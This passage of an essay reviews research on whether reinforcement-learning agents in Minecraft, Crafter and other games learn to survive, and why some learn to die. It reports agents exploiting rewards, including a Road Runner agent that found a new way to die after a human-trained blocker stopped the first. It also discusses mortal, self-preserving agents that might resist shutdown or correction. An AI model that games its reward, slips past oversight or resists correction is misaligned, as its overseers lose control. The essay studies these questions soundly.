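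According to the team, the agent learned to explore new terrain while avoiding monsters, drowning and falls, and it behaved differently by day and by night. It was noticeably better than its starting policy at moving around and keeping away from monsters. The team does not list eating among the agent's skills.

In another experiment, the agent earned reward only for items.

| Items | Reward for each |
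|---|---|
| Common (wood, dirt, cobblestone, sand) | +1 |
| Middling (coal, iron ore, planks) | +5 |
| Rare (better than iron ore) | +25 |

The agent earned no reward for eating, sheltering or avoiding damage. The team expected it to learn these behaviors anyway, since a dead player collects no items. This is a small-scale version of the instrumental convergence argument, and the expectation largely failed. The agent gathered both common and rare materials well, but it never learned to eat or build shelters, and it kept dying when it faced hunger or the dangers of the night.

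The team concluded that the link between collecting items and staying alive was too indirect for the agent to discover. They suggested that ordinary reinforcement learning may be unable to teach some complex behaviours in a game like Minecraft unless the agent first sees demonstrations or gets a reward for each part of the task. They also blamed the policy they started from, because earlier training had narrowed it to gathering and crafting.

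The second explanation seems stronger to me. OpenAI reports that VPT's tuned policy made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute episodes, a task that takes people more than 20 minutes on average, so the policy has learned to work fast. Ten minutes is also about the length of daytime in Minecraft, so the policy had hardly any experience of night, and going without food for that long does it little harm. VPT's original policy, trained by imitation, did hunt and eat, but the later training did little to reinforce those habits.

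In a third experiment, this policy proved hard to redirect. The team tried to teach it to make an iron sword in five phases, with a penalty of 50 for dying and 0.1 for every step. Each phase used 10,000 steps, a little over eight minutes of play, in ten parallel worlds. The agent either stuck to its old behaviour or wandered at random. The team suspects that it had acquired an internal goal that overrode the new reward. Too little training would explain the failure just as well, because VPT's own reinforcement learning took 1.3 million episodes. A penalty for straying from the previous phase's policy also made it harder for the agent to change its behaviour. In addition, the step penalties over 500 steps added up to the penalty for dying, so without discounting, an agent that couldn't earn the rewards would have done best to die early.

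Taken at face value, the first two experiments suggest that self-maintenance depends on what the designer rewards, because the agent avoided danger when rewarded for it and neglected itself when not. But the team reports no survival times or death rates for either agent, so readers have to rely on its description. The two experiments also differed in more than the reward, since the team describes the extra night starts only for the survival agent. Crafter agents, after billions of steps in a game where thirst kills within minutes, kept drinking without a reward for each drink. The Minecraft result is better evidence that survival is hard to learn as a means to another goal than that agents never learn it that way.

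Other recent Minecraft experiments provide little evidence about hunger because their episodes are short. In *Self-supervised Hierarchical Visual Reasoning with World Model* (2026), agents in iron armour fight monsters for at most 1,000 steps, or 50 seconds. They lose reward when they lose health, and death ends the episode, so they have to learn to dodge or raise a shield, but they don't need to learn to eat. The episodes in *Completion at the Boundary (CaB)* (2026) last 30 or 90 seconds, and a player who dies drops its items, returns to the starting area and carries on.

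### Why avoiding death is hard to learn

One obstacle to learning self-preservation is the delay between a mistake and its consequences. A Crafter player who never drinks loses no health until step 210, which may be long after it should have started looking for water. PPO evaluates an action mainly by the unexpected gains or losses in the next few steps. With Naderi and colleagues' settings, one that comes 20 steps later has about 1% of the weight of an immediate one. The agent can therefore connect a missed drink with a death only through its value function, which needs many episodes to learn to predict the loss early enough for the agent to act.

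Plants are the extreme case because a sapling needs more than 300 steps to ripen. At a discount factor of 0.99, the reward for eating it is worth less than 0.05 when the player plants it. That fits the table of success rates, where the rate for eating a plant stayed at zero for the first 100 million steps.

The second obstacle is that an agent gets little practice with the dangers that kill it. The Minecraft team noticed that an agent that dies soon after dark starts again in daylight, so most of its experience comes from the part of the game it can already handle. If every episode starts at dawn and the agent dies 1,000 steps after a 12,000-step day, night makes up 8% of its experience. Starting 70% of episodes at night and the rest at random times of day would raise that to about 36%. Crafter has the same problem, since its episodes begin in daylight and darkness sets in at about step 148.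 After a million steps of training, Naderi and colleagues' agent lived for about 150 steps on average, so it typically died just as its first night began.

A third obstacle is that an agent can forget a danger once it has learned to avoid it, because it no longer meets it. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) studies this in deep Q-networks, which learn the value of each action from a store of recent experience. As the old deaths drop out of the store, the network gradually forgets them, and its policy can drift back towards the danger. A large penalty for dying doesn't solve the problem, because the penalty drops out of the store along with the deaths.

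They demonstrated it with a simple game. The player stands on a hill and can step left or right. It earns more reward the higher it stands, but it dies if it goes over the edge at the top. The solution is to turn back before the edge. The network soon found a good policy, but with more training it collapsed into always walking uphill, and the player began to die again.

Lipton and colleagues added a second network, which they call a fear model, to predict the probability F that the player will die within a certain number of steps. It keeps its own permanent store of the moments that came before deaths. The main network then learns from a lower target:

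new target = old target − λ · F(next state)

where λ sets the strength of the fear. With this change, the players on the hill stopped dying within 14 episodes. The warning has to come early enough, however. In a game about balancing a pole on a cart, some agents' fear models gave a warning only five steps before the pole fell, when it was too late to save it.

The results on Atari games were mixed. Fear reduced deaths in Asteroids and raised the score. In Seaquest, where a diver has to surface for oxygen, it raised the score but left the death rate about the same. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agent may have been giving up lives to score more points.

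Forgetting is probably not the main obstacle in Crafter yet. Even among Park and colleagues' long-lived agents, 31% of episodes ended before the time limit, so deaths never became rare enough to vanish from the training data. Fear could also do harm in Crafter. Lipton and colleagues prove that a fearful agent loses little reward if the best policy rarely goes near danger. But Crafter's ores lie close to lava, so an agent that feared every cell near it would have trouble reaching a diamond.

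## When the agent chooses to die

Agents in these games often die because they never learned to survive, but an agent can also die because its rewards make death the better option. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) analyses when this happens for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. This agent is a variant of AIXI, a mathematical model of general intelligence that no computer could run.

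### Death as zero reward for ever

In their model, the agent acts, the environment returns a percept (an observation together with a reward), and the cycle repeats. The agent dies at a given step if the environment returns no percept. Without a percept, the agent can't choose another action. The probability of death is whatever remains after adding up the probabilities of all possible percepts. In the notation of the earlier sections, the value of dying takes two lines to derive:

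value of an action = sum over percepts of P(percept) × (reward + γ · value of what follows)

if death is certain, every P(percept) is 0, so the value is 0

Martin and colleagues compare this with another definition, in which death is a state that the agent can never leave and in which it always gets the same percept. They prove that the agent behaves identically under both definitions if the reward in the death state is 0. Death therefore has an implicit value of zero, even if no programmer specified it.

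If rewards are never negative and some other action leads to a positive value, the agent will not take an action that is certain to kill it. If all rewards are negative and a fatal action is available, the agent takes it.

This is odd because adding a constant to every reward normally doesn't change the agent's behavior. Suppose an agent earns 0.8 per step for as long as it lives, which is worth 80 at a discount factor of 0.99. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, the same life is worth −20. In a game that never ended, every policy would lose the same 100 points, so the agent would behave as before. But dying is still worth 0, so it is now the best option instead of the worst.

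The same problem occurs in adversarial imitation learning, which trains an agent to copy an expert by rewarding it when a second network, the discriminator, classifies its actions as the expert's. If D is the discriminator's estimated probability that an action came from the expert, the reward log D is never positive and the reward −log(1 − D) is never negative. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports that negative rewards bias the agent towards ending the episode and positive ones towards prolonging it, whatever the expert did. It proposes a reward that can take either sign. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) adds that if an episode can end in several ways, heavy penalties may lead the agent to end it the quickest way instead of finishing the task.

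Crafter has both positive and negative rewards, so neither theorem applies to it directly, but the same comparison between continuing and dying does. Late in an episode, when the remaining positive rewards are few and far away, the expected penalties for losing health can bring the value of continuing below zero.

### The lava deaths in Craftax-Classic

Naderi and colleagues found signs of such a reversal in the PPO agent from the previous section. Of the 10,000 episodes they recorded after 10 billion steps of training, only five reached the 10,000-step limit, and most of the others ended in lava.

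| Measurement | Share |
|---|---|
| Episodes that ended in lava | 69.0% |
| – among episodes with a diamond | 78.0% |
| – among episodes without a diamond | 64.2% |
| Just before lava: predicted value below zero | 71.84% |
| Just before lava: food, water or energy at 2 or below | 99.2% |
| Just before lava: full health | 57.2% |

Naderi and colleagues attribute the deaths to what the value function had learned. In one episode they plot step by step, the player had unlocked almost everything except the diamond by step 300. The predicted value fell close to zero and stayed there until the player found a diamond at step 610. The agent has no memory, so it seems to judge its progress by what the player is carrying. When they swapped the belongings of players early and late in an episode, the late belongings lowered the predicted value in both the early and the late scene in 89.1% of cases.

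After the last achievement, only changes in health can add to or reduce the agent's reward. Naderi and colleagues report that dying in lava in Craftax-Classic brings no negative reward, so an agent about to starve can avoid the coming losses by walking into it. They call states with a negative predicted value "depressed" and describe the lava as "the coward's way out", but the experiment gives no evidence about feelings.

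PPO learns from the gap between the outcome and the value function's prediction, which shows how such a habit could form. Entering lava pays 0, so

lesson from entering lava = 0 − V(state)

The agent becomes less likely to repeat the action if the prediction was 0.5, since the result is half a point worse than expected, and more likely to repeat it if the prediction was −0.1, since the result is then better than expected. This requires no planning, because an agent early in training might stumble into lava while its water was running out, and training would make it more likely to do so again in just those situations.

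Naderi and colleagues trained their second agent for 10 billion steps, with an extra penalty of 2 for dying but no penalty for reaching the time limit. This agent stopped walking into lava and did better at the two hardest achievements.

### What lava costs in the two versions of the game

In the original game, Hafner's reward formula deducts 0.9 when a player at full health touches lava and 0.5 when the player has five health points. Craftax-Classic would have no such penalty if its program ended the episode on contact but left the player's health unchanged. *Craftax* lists the remake's departures from Crafter, such as limits on the number of creatures and growing plants, and a different method of generating worlds. The list doesn't mention lava, so the designers may not have intended any such change.

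It matters a great deal once no achievements remain. Let h₀ be the player's health now, h₁ its health after one step, and so on, with zeros after death. Rearranging the sum of the discounted health rewards in the original game gives

health part of the return = −h₀/10 + (1 − γ)/10 · (h₁ + γ·h₂ + γ²·h₃ + …)

The agent can't change the first term. The second is equivalent to a small reward for every step alive, proportional to health. At a discount factor of 0.99, this reward is 0.009 per step at full health. The original Crafter therefore rewards survival itself in effect, although its code contains no such reward. Dying at once is the worst outcome, and the best policy is to stay alive and healthy for as long as possible.

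Dying in lava in Craftax-Classic doesn't incur the final loss of health, so in the formula it has the same effect as freezing the player's health at its current level for ever. No future can be better than full health for ever, so the best policy is to recover to full health and then walk into the lava. Living on in perfect health would be equally good, but any risk of injury makes it worse.

The table below gives the return from several courses of action at a discount factor of 0.99, assuming no achievements remain and health recovers at the same rate in both versions.

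| Course of action | Crafter | Craftax-Classic |
|---|---|---|
| Full health: enter lava | −0.90 | 0 |
| Full health: stay at full health for ever | 0 | 0 |
| Full health, water just empty: die of thirst | −0.42 | −0.42 |
| Health 5: enter lava | −0.50 | 0 |
| Health 5: recover, then enter lava | −0.10 | +0.22 |
| Health 5: recover, then stay at full health | +0.22 | +0.22 |

In Craftax-Classic, a player certain to die of thirst does better to enter lava than to wait, but in the original Crafter it does better to wait. An agent trained in Crafter should therefore not develop the habit of entering lava, even when it has little left to do. Naderi and colleagues did not train an agent in Crafter, although this would be a simple test of their explanation.

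### Choice, indifference or accident

Lava in Crafter doesn't flow, and monsters can't push the player into it, so every lava death follows from a move that the policy picked. But not every such death is a meaningful choice, because PPO picks its actions partly at random, and training includes a small bonus for keeping them varied. If a player beside lava has a 0.1% chance of moving into it at each step, it will die within 500 such steps about 39% of the time.

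Of the episodes in which the player had a diamond, 78.0% ended in lava, compared with 64.2% of the rest. The player may choose to die because it has less left to gain once it has a diamond. But the search for diamonds also takes it through the parts of the mountains where lava lies, so the difference could come from more accidents there.

Most of these players also had achievements left to earn. The percentages imply that about 60% of the lava deaths came in episodes without a diamond. Players ate a ripe plant in only about a fifth of the episodes, so many of those with a diamond had an achievement left too. Choice remains a plausible explanation only because the discount factor can leave a player with little to gain from surviving, even when achievements remain. At a discount factor of 0.99, a diamond 300 steps away is worth 0.05. Suppose a player's water has just fallen to 2 and it will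 never find a lake. The health losses ahead of it are worth about −0.27, and a diamond 100 steps away would have to be roughly 74% likely to make up for them.

The 99.2% figure looks like the best evidence for choice, since it suggests that players entered lava when trouble was near. The strength of that evidence depends on how often players had a need at 2 or below at other times, which Naderi and colleagues do not report. Low needs may have been common, because a player that takes one early nap and then stays awake has its energy at 2 or below from about step 260, and half of the players lived beyond step 632.

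The predicted values have the same gap, because they stay near zero for much of the later episode and could be slightly negative in many ordinary states. In the other 28% of lava deaths, or nearly 2,000 episodes, the prediction was not negative. Training should have discouraged the agent from entering lava in those states, so these deaths look more like accidents.

The deaths could also fall between choice and accident, with the agent indifferent to lava. If the predicted value is almost exactly zero, entering lava is neither better nor worse than expected, and training teaches the agent nothing about it. The agent would then stop avoiding lava without seeking it. An indifferent agent would die at a rate that depended on how much time it spent beside lava, while one that sought death would head for lava when its food, water or energy ran low. The recorded episodes could show which is happening.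 Naderi and colleagues could also use their method of altering one detail at a time, refilling the food, water and energy of players about to enter lava to see whether the policy became less likely to take that step.

The penalty experiment can't separate these readings either. A penalty of 2 changes the learning signal from entering lava to −2 − V(state), which discourages deliberate and accidental deaths alike. The penalty does change the best policy. For the player at full health whose water has just run out, entering lava is now worth −2 and dying of thirst about −0.87, so the player should wait, and drink if it can. But an agent that had only ever died by accident would also learn to keep further away from lava.

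Naderi and colleagues trained one agent in each condition, both from the same random seed, so they can't say how much the result would vary between runs. The agents also differed in their learning rate, which sets how strongly each batch of play changes the networks and falls steadily to zero over a training run. The first agent's run was planned for 100 billion steps, so at 10 billion steps its learning rate was still 90% of the starting value. The second agent's had fallen to zero by then, which might have made its behaviour steadier with or without a penalty.

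As the previous section described, Park and colleagues saw the same contrast between the standard reward and a penalty for dying, so the general pattern doesn't depend on these two runs alone. Many of the lava deaths therefore probably happened because the agent had little to gain by staying alive, though the number of accidents is unknown.

### Dying for points in other games

A clearer case comes from Road Runner, an Atari game in which a bird collects seed while a coyote chases it. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes agents that learn to die at a precise moment near the end of the first level. The bird then repeats part of that level, where the agent scores more points than it can on the second, which takes a long time to master. The agent loses a life but the episode continues, so it learns to die when it values going back more than carrying on. This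 strategy scores well, and *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017) notes that agents usually reach superhuman scores in Road Runner with an exploit that looks nothing like human play.

Saunders and colleagues tried to stop these deaths. A person watched the agent for about four and a half hours and blocked any move that was about to kill the bird on the first level. A second network then learned to imitate the person and took over. The agent rarely died at first, but after 16 million frames its death rate had risen almost to that of an unsupervised agent. It had found a new way to die by running along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the coyote. The blocking network had apparently not learned to recognise danger in that position. The researchers corrected mistakes in its training examples and retrained it, which cut the rate from 0.002 deaths per frame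 to 0.0001.

This is much stronger evidence that an agent can learn to seek death than the lava deaths are. The bird went to a particular place and waited, and the agent found a second way to die when the first was blocked. Random exploration could have led it to the corner, but only the extra points explain why it kept going back.

Another of their agents shows why a death shouldn't always be read as a preference. Nobody blocked its moves after the first phase of training. The penalty for dying on the first level was far larger than the most it could earn in an episode, so dying there was never worthwhile. It kept dying anyway, and sometimes got stuck in a policy that killed the bird quickly. Saunders and colleagues traced similar relapses in Pong to forgetting.

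In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) built a small strategy game to study how well people understand reinforcement learning agents. Each turn, the agent's tank must attack one of four targets. The agent gains points for damaging enemies and loses points for damaging friends, and its tank carries its remaining health from one map to the next. Near the end of a task, when its health was low, the agent tended to go on what the researchers call "suicide" missions.

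One of the study's 124 participants, who had seen the agent's predictions for each kind of reward, explained that as the tank got weaker, the agent would soon be able to survive only by attacking friends, which carried a massive penalty. The participant said the agent therefore gave a positive value to its own destruction and attacked the largest base. This is the lava argument with the penalty for harming friends in place of the loss of health.

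In this game the agent overestimated its future penalties. It predicted large losses from attacking friends, although once trained it never seemed to attack one unless it had no other option. Anderson and colleagues trace the error to the learning method, which counted the agent's random exploratory moves as part of its future behaviour. They do not say that the error caused the fatal attacks, but it shows that an agent can undervalue survival because it expects to play worse than it will. The Road Runner agent had a related problem, since it would have had no reason to go back to the first level if it had mastered the second.

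### Whether anything is left to gain

If the lava deaths were even partly chosen, they support the view that the agent valued survival as a means to reward. It had kept its players alive through several hundred steps of hunger, thirst and monsters while achievements were within reach. If survival mattered only as a means, it should lose its value once no reward remained, and the agent's caution lapsed at about that point. An agent that valued survival for its own sake, or avoided lava purely out of habit, would have kept avoiding it, since neither motive depends on how much reward is left.

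The same deaths also support the view that self-preservation in these games results from design choices. Hafner set 22 achievements and rewarded each only once. Naderi and colleagues chose a discount factor that makes a diamond 300 steps away almost worthless. The remake removed the penalty for dying in lava, perhaps by oversight. Small changes to any of these could reverse the best policy. For example, a reward of 0.006 for each step alive would be enough to make a player in Craftax-Classic wait to die of thirst instead of entering the lava. The original game's health rule is already worth 0.009 per step at full health.

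These two conclusions are compatible. The agent's reason to survive came from the rewards it could still earn, and people decided how many there would be. An experiment could distinguish deliberate deaths from accidental ones by giving +1 for every diamond instead of only the first, while adding no penalty for lava or death. Agents that had been walking into lava because they had nothing left to do should then stop, while those that had been stumbling into it should keep dying at a similar rate, at least until the larger future reward taught them to be more careful.

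## How a trained agent values food and water, and how that differs from a built-in need

Deaths in lava are indirect evidence of what an agent values. Naderi and colleagues also examined the agent's value function directly. They took recorded moments of play and changed one thing at a time, such as the player's water level. They then compared the value function's predictions before and after, so any difference came from that change.

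### The counterfactual test

For water, they took the first moment in each episode when water was in view and the player's water level would rise exactly five steps later. This gave 9,473 moments from 10,000 episodes. The same method gave 9,692 moments before the player ate a cow. They then made eight versions of each moment, with health set to 2 or 9, the relevant need set to 0 or 9, and the water or cows either left in view or removed. They replaced removed water with grass.

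The measure is the difference that a visible resource makes to the prediction:

value added = V(health, need, resource in view) − V(health, need, resource removed)

If the value function has learned what water is for, the value added should be highest when the player is both badly hurt and out of water. Naderi and colleagues counted a moment as a success only if the value added in that condition was above zero and higher than in the other three.

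| Value added at health 2 with the need at 0 | Water | Cows |
|---|---|---|
| Above zero | 94.46% | 99.49% |
| Higher than at health 2 with the need at 9 | 98.47% | 99.82% |
| Higher than at health 9 with the need at 0 | 85.63% | 83.53% |
| Above zero and highest of all four | 82.25% | 83.24% |

The 95% confidence intervals for the last row extend less than one percentage point either side. If the four conditions were ordered at random, this one would be highest in only a quarter of moments, so the agent's value function has clearly learned to value food and water according to need.

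The trained agent responds to hunger and thirst more reliably than to health. Most of the failures come from the third row, where the agent valued a resource at least as much for a healthy player as for a badly hurt one. That isn't always a mistake, because a player with two health points may soon die even if it drinks, for instance if a zombie is nearby.

In a separate test, Naderi and colleagues took 1,883 moments just before the player ate its first ripe plant and replaced the plant with an unripe one. The value function's prediction fell in 99.31% of cases, by 0.652 on average. The test didn't vary hunger, so this result mostly reflects the achievement for eating the plant.

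### Where the value of water comes from

Water could be valuable because it prevents health losses or because it keeps the player alive to earn achievements, and the test can't separate the two. Suppose a player has no achievements left to earn and its water level is at zero, with one lake in view and the next nearest 60 steps away. At a discount factor of 0.99, the health rewards alone make the nearer lake worth about 0.44 to a player with two health points, which would otherwise die on the way to the farther one, and about 0.12 to a player at full health. Future achievements would widen the gap, but the lake is already worth more to the player with low health, as Naderi and colleagues predicted.

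Many of the chosen moments probably came just before the player's first drink, which earns an achievement. The agent can't remember whether it has earned that achievement, so an empty water bar might also be a clue that it hasn't. Some of the extra value of water to a thirsty player could come from this clue.

Naderi and colleagues could learn more by combining this test with their swap of early and late belongings. If late belongings also reduced the value that water adds, that would suggest the agent values water partly as a means to achievements. If water stayed just as valuable, the health reward would be the more likely explanation.

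The results also don't show that the policy, which picks the actions, follows these values. All the players in the sample were about to drink or eat, so the policy was already doing something sensible in the original scenes. No test checked whether a player becomes more likely to head for the lake when its water is set to 0, and less likely when it is set to 9. Testing only these two extremes also doesn't show at what water level thirst starts to matter.

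Passing that test would not show that the agent has a goal of living. Its value function predicts reward, not length of life, and the same agent died in lava in most of its episodes.

### Making the need itself the reward

A designer can instead reward the agent for relieving its needs. The standard formula comes from Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, who wanted to explain how animals learn to keep their bodies stable. Each internal level, such as water or temperature, has a set point, its ideal value. The drive measures how far the body is from all its set points:

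D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Here h₁ is the current level of the first need and h₁* its set point, and n and m are constants that shape the drive. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

reward = D(before) − D(after)

For example, suppose the set points for food and water are both 9, with n = 4 and m = 2. A player with full food and a water level of 5 is 4 points short, so its drive is √(4⁴) = 16. One drink raises the water level to 6 and lowers the drive to 9, so the reward is 7. The table compares this with Crafter's direct reward for the same drink.

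| Before the drink | Drive reduction | Crafter |
|---|---|---|
| Water 5, food 9 | +7 | +1 if first, otherwise 0 |
| Water 8, food 9 | +1 | +1 if first, otherwise 0 |
| Water 5, food 6 | +5.6 | +1 if first, otherwise 0 |
| Water 9, food 9, if water could rise to 10 | −1 | +1 if first, otherwise 0 |

With a drive-reduction reward, a drink is worth more when the player is thirstier and less when it is hungrier. The reward also punishes drinking too much, a property that Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) stress in their review, *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*. Here the designer has written the dependence on need into the reward, whereas Naderi and colleagues' agent had to learn it from experience.

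Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent maximising this reward also keeps its body as close as possible to the set points. Adding up the discounted rewards shows why:

return = D₀ − (1 − γ) · (D₁ + γ·D₂ + γ²·D₃ + …)

The agent can't change its starting drive, D₀, so it can raise the return only by keeping later drives low. Without discounting (γ = 1), the second term would vanish, and the return over a fixed period would depend only on the first and last drives. A long thirst then wouldn't lower the return as long as the agent drank at the end.

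Crafter already contains a small reward of this kind. If the drive is the number of missing health points divided by 10, the reduction in drive equals Crafter's health reward. Health is therefore a built-in need in Crafter, unlike food, water and energy.

### A simulated animal with two appetites

Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, used this kind of reward to train a simulated four-legged animal, which had to learn to walk by controlling its eight joints. It lived in a walled field with ten red and ten blue food balls, and each colour supplied a different nutrient. The set point for both nutrients was 0, and each ball raised its nutrient by 0.1. The animal died if either level fell below −1 or rose above +1, so it could die of overeating as well as starvation. An animal that started at the set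 point and never ate would starve in about five and a half minutes of simulated time.

The drive was the sum of the squares of the two nutrient levels, and the reward was 100 times the reduction in drive, minus small penalties for effort and bad posture. Before those penalties, raising a nutrient from −0.3 to −0.2 gave a reward of 5, while raising it from 0 to 0.1 gave a reward of −1. The agents got no reward for walking or finding food, but they learned to do both with PPO. In the basic version, they chose the colour of food that supplied the nutrient they were short of.

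The researchers also changed the animals' priorities by giving the blue nutrient up to 16 times the weight of the red one in the drive, and the animals then let their red levels drift further from the set point. This direct control over priorities is the clearest difference from Crafter, whose designer decided what the player needs to survive but left the agent to learn how much each need matters.

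The animals' need for each nutrient was built in, but they still had to learn which food met it. In a later test, every ball held the same mixture of nutrients. Animals short of the blue nutrient seem to have kept collecting blue balls, which they had learned to value in training, even when the mixture was mostly red.

### A need can be met without its purpose

A built-in need is useful only if relieving it achieves what the designer wanted. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested what happens when an agent can relieve its needs directly. The agents had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. They had artificial needs to see new views, pick things up and open doors, which were meant to help them learn the task. Some agents also had an action that reset all three needs at once.

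Agents learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without the reset action, but in only 2 with it. The reward didn't favour failing the task, since relieving needs could earn at most the starting drive of 0.75. In every layout checked, Metoyer found a way to earn more by finishing the task. The best strategy was to reset the needs once or twice and then go to the goal. With the reset action, the agents' actions stayed close to random, which suggests that it mainly stopped them from learning. In one set of runs, a penalty of 0.1 per reset was enough for every agent to learn the task.

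An agent that values water only as a means to survival has no reason to seek relief that doesn't help it survive. If Crafter had an action that filled the water bar on the screen but left the player just as thirsty, this agent would get no extra reward for using it, but an agent rewarded for the reading on the bar would.

### Thirst as a means and as an end

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) describes a grid world in which the agent values relieving thirst for its own sake, while the experimenters value it only as a means to eating. Food is in one corner and water in another, at locations that vary between agents. Eating satisfies hunger for one step. After the agent drinks, its thirst has a 10% chance of returning at each step, and it can't eat while thirsty. Each agent lives for 75,000 steps, and the experimenters judge it only by its fitness, the number of those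 steps it spends not hungry.

They searched for the reward that would produce the highest fitness. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave one value to each combination of hunger and thirst. The best was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | +1.0 | +0.5 |

The top row matters most because agents are hungry most of the time. In that row, a hungry agent receives an extra penalty of 0.04 for every step it is thirsty, although thirst doesn't count towards fitness. With the discount factor of 0.99, drinking avoids about 0.37 in penalties compared with staying thirsty. A meal eaten while not thirsty adds 0.51.

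Every reward function that beat the best one based on hunger alone included a penalty for thirst. But only a narrow range of penalties gave any advantage, and fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04. Some reward functions kept agents free of thirst for much longer, but those agents didn't eat often enough.

The thirst penalty helps because an agent's life is short. With unlimited practice, an agent rewarded only for eating could learn that it has to drink first. The penalty gives it a reason to drink before it has learned this. The item-collecting agent in Minecraft had the same problem and never learned to eat.

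For the experimenters, drinking is therefore only a means to eating, but for the agent, relief from thirst is part of the reward, just as eating is. An agent rewarded only for eating would also walk back and forth between food and water, so watching the two agents wouldn't reveal which reward each had. The difference would show if the rules changed so that thirsty agents could eat.

This shows how a process that selects for one result can build in a reward for something else that leads to it. Singh and colleagues offer this as an account of how evolution gave animals their rewards. It doesn't prove that the agents valued survival, since nothing in their world can kill them.

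A person doesn't need to choose the final rewards. In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2024), simulated creatures inherit their reward settings from a parent, which adjusts them according to its own experience before passing them on. The population gave up a behaviour that was rewarded at first but harmed it. Bailey still chose the initial rewards and the rule for updating them.

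### Mortal agents and care for others

Some researchers want to give AI systems needs and the possibility of death. *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents* (Horibe and Yoshida, 2024) proposes keeping the body stable as an open-ended objective for autonomous agents. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) argues that such agents could also learn to care about others.

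Their argument starts from vulnerability (damage makes it harder for the agent to look after itself) and mortality (some damage is permanent). They argue that an agent must keep many options open to survive for long in an unpredictable world. The technical term is empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what happens next, and a dead agent has none. Other agents can increase or reduce these options, so a far-sighted agent has reason to protect the agents it depends on. Over time, it might come to treat reliable partners as part of itself.

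In the first part of this argument, other agents have only instrumental value. This explains why an agent would help a useful partner, but not why it would help one that could no longer do anything in return. The idea that the agent's sense of self expands is meant to explain the second case, and it needs separate evidence.

The most direct evidence cited comes from Yoshida and Man (2025), *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*. In their simplest experiment, one agent controls the food and can either eat it or pass it to a partner that can't feed itself. Each has high or low energy, and the episode ends if either stays low for ten steps. Agents rewarded only for their own energy rarely shared. Letting them see the partner's energy made no real difference. They shared reliably only when the researchers added half of the partner's drive to their own.

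In a larger version, the agent had to carry food across a row of cells and infer the partner's energy from outward signals. Pairs lasted about 340 steps when the agent could only infer the partner's need, and about 2,800 when that need also counted towards the agent's own drive.

The agents let their partners starve, even though this ended their own episode too, because they lost no reward by it. An agent that always eats keeps its energy high, so its drive never changes and its reward is 0 at every step. The end of the episode is also worth 0. When half of the partner's drive also counts toward the agent's reward, feeding a partner with low energy adds 1.47 (before scaling), while the risk to the agent's own energy subtracts an expected 0.29.

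The experiment therefore gives little evidence that mortality leads to care. The agents were mortal in every condition, but they shared only when the researchers built the partner's need into the reward. Christov-Moore and colleagues interpret this as extending the agent's self to include the partner. That describes the new reward fairly, but the researchers made the extension rather than the agent.

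The same arithmetic affects how dangerous a built-in need might be, because a need gives an agent a reason to stay alive only if the agent is rewarded for being in a good state, and not just for returning to one. With drive reduction, the return can never exceed the starting drive. An agent whose needs are all met has a starting drive of 0, so no future gives it a higher return than ending immediately. It has reason to avoid starving, because its drive would rise on the way, but no reason to avoid a sudden, painless end. By contrast, the simulated foragers in ForageWorld receive a reward of up to 0.5 for every step that their levels stay high. At a discount factor of 0.99, an endless well-fed life gives them a return of up to 50, which they would lose by dying.

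Empowerment is of the second, more worrying kind, because an agent has it only while it is alive. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that a general AI agent driven to preserve itself may be especially dangerous, and that well-meaning people might create one because they want a more human-like companion. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent motivated to persist might resist shutdown or correction. But they argue that a powerful agent with no stake in the world could be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one might accept correction because it shares our priorities.

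That reply works only if the agent acquires those shared priorities, and the food-sharing experiment gives reason to doubt that it would. Its agents learned to look after themselves from their own needs alone, but they learned to look after others only when the designers made that a need too. If a more capable agent developed in the same way, it could acquire a drive to survive before it cared about the people around it.

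## Whether self-maintenance lasts when the reward or the rules change

A trained Crafter agent that drinks whenever its water runs low might do so for any of three reasons. It might have a fixed habit, in which a low water bar and a nearby lake trigger drinking regardless of what drinking achieves. It might drink to stay alive and earn other rewards. Or it might value drinking for its own sake. These look the same in ordinary Crafter, where a thirsty player nearly always benefits from a drink, so researchers have to change the reward or the rules to tell them apart.

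| Change to the game | Habit | Means | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drink costs more health than thirst does | Keeps drinking | Stops | Keeps drinking unless the harm outweighs the drink |
| The water bar still falls, but an empty bar does no harm | Keeps drinking when the bar is low | Stops | Keeps drinking |
| All reward moves to a new task far from water | Drinks as before when a lake is near | Drinks as much as the new task requires | Drinks even at the new task's expense |

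In the second change, the bar has to keep falling. If it stayed full, nothing would trigger the habit, so an agent that drank out of habit and an agent that drank as a means to an end would both stop drinking.

The table lists similar answers for an agent that drinks out of habit and one that values drinking as an end, so telling them apart requires another test, such as walling off the lake with stone. An agent that valued drinking would dig through the wall or look for other water, while a simple habit would fail because the scene no longer matched its trigger.

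The "means" column also applies only if the agent can find out about the change. A network that has stopped learning and has no memory can't discover that water is now poisonous, so it will keep drinking even if it learned to drink only for the results. DreamerV3 has the same limitation despite its world model, because it uses the model to train its policy and then chooses actions directly from the policy. A fair test would let the agent keep learning and measure how quickly it stopped drinking, or use an agent that can read the new rules.

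### Keys that open nothing

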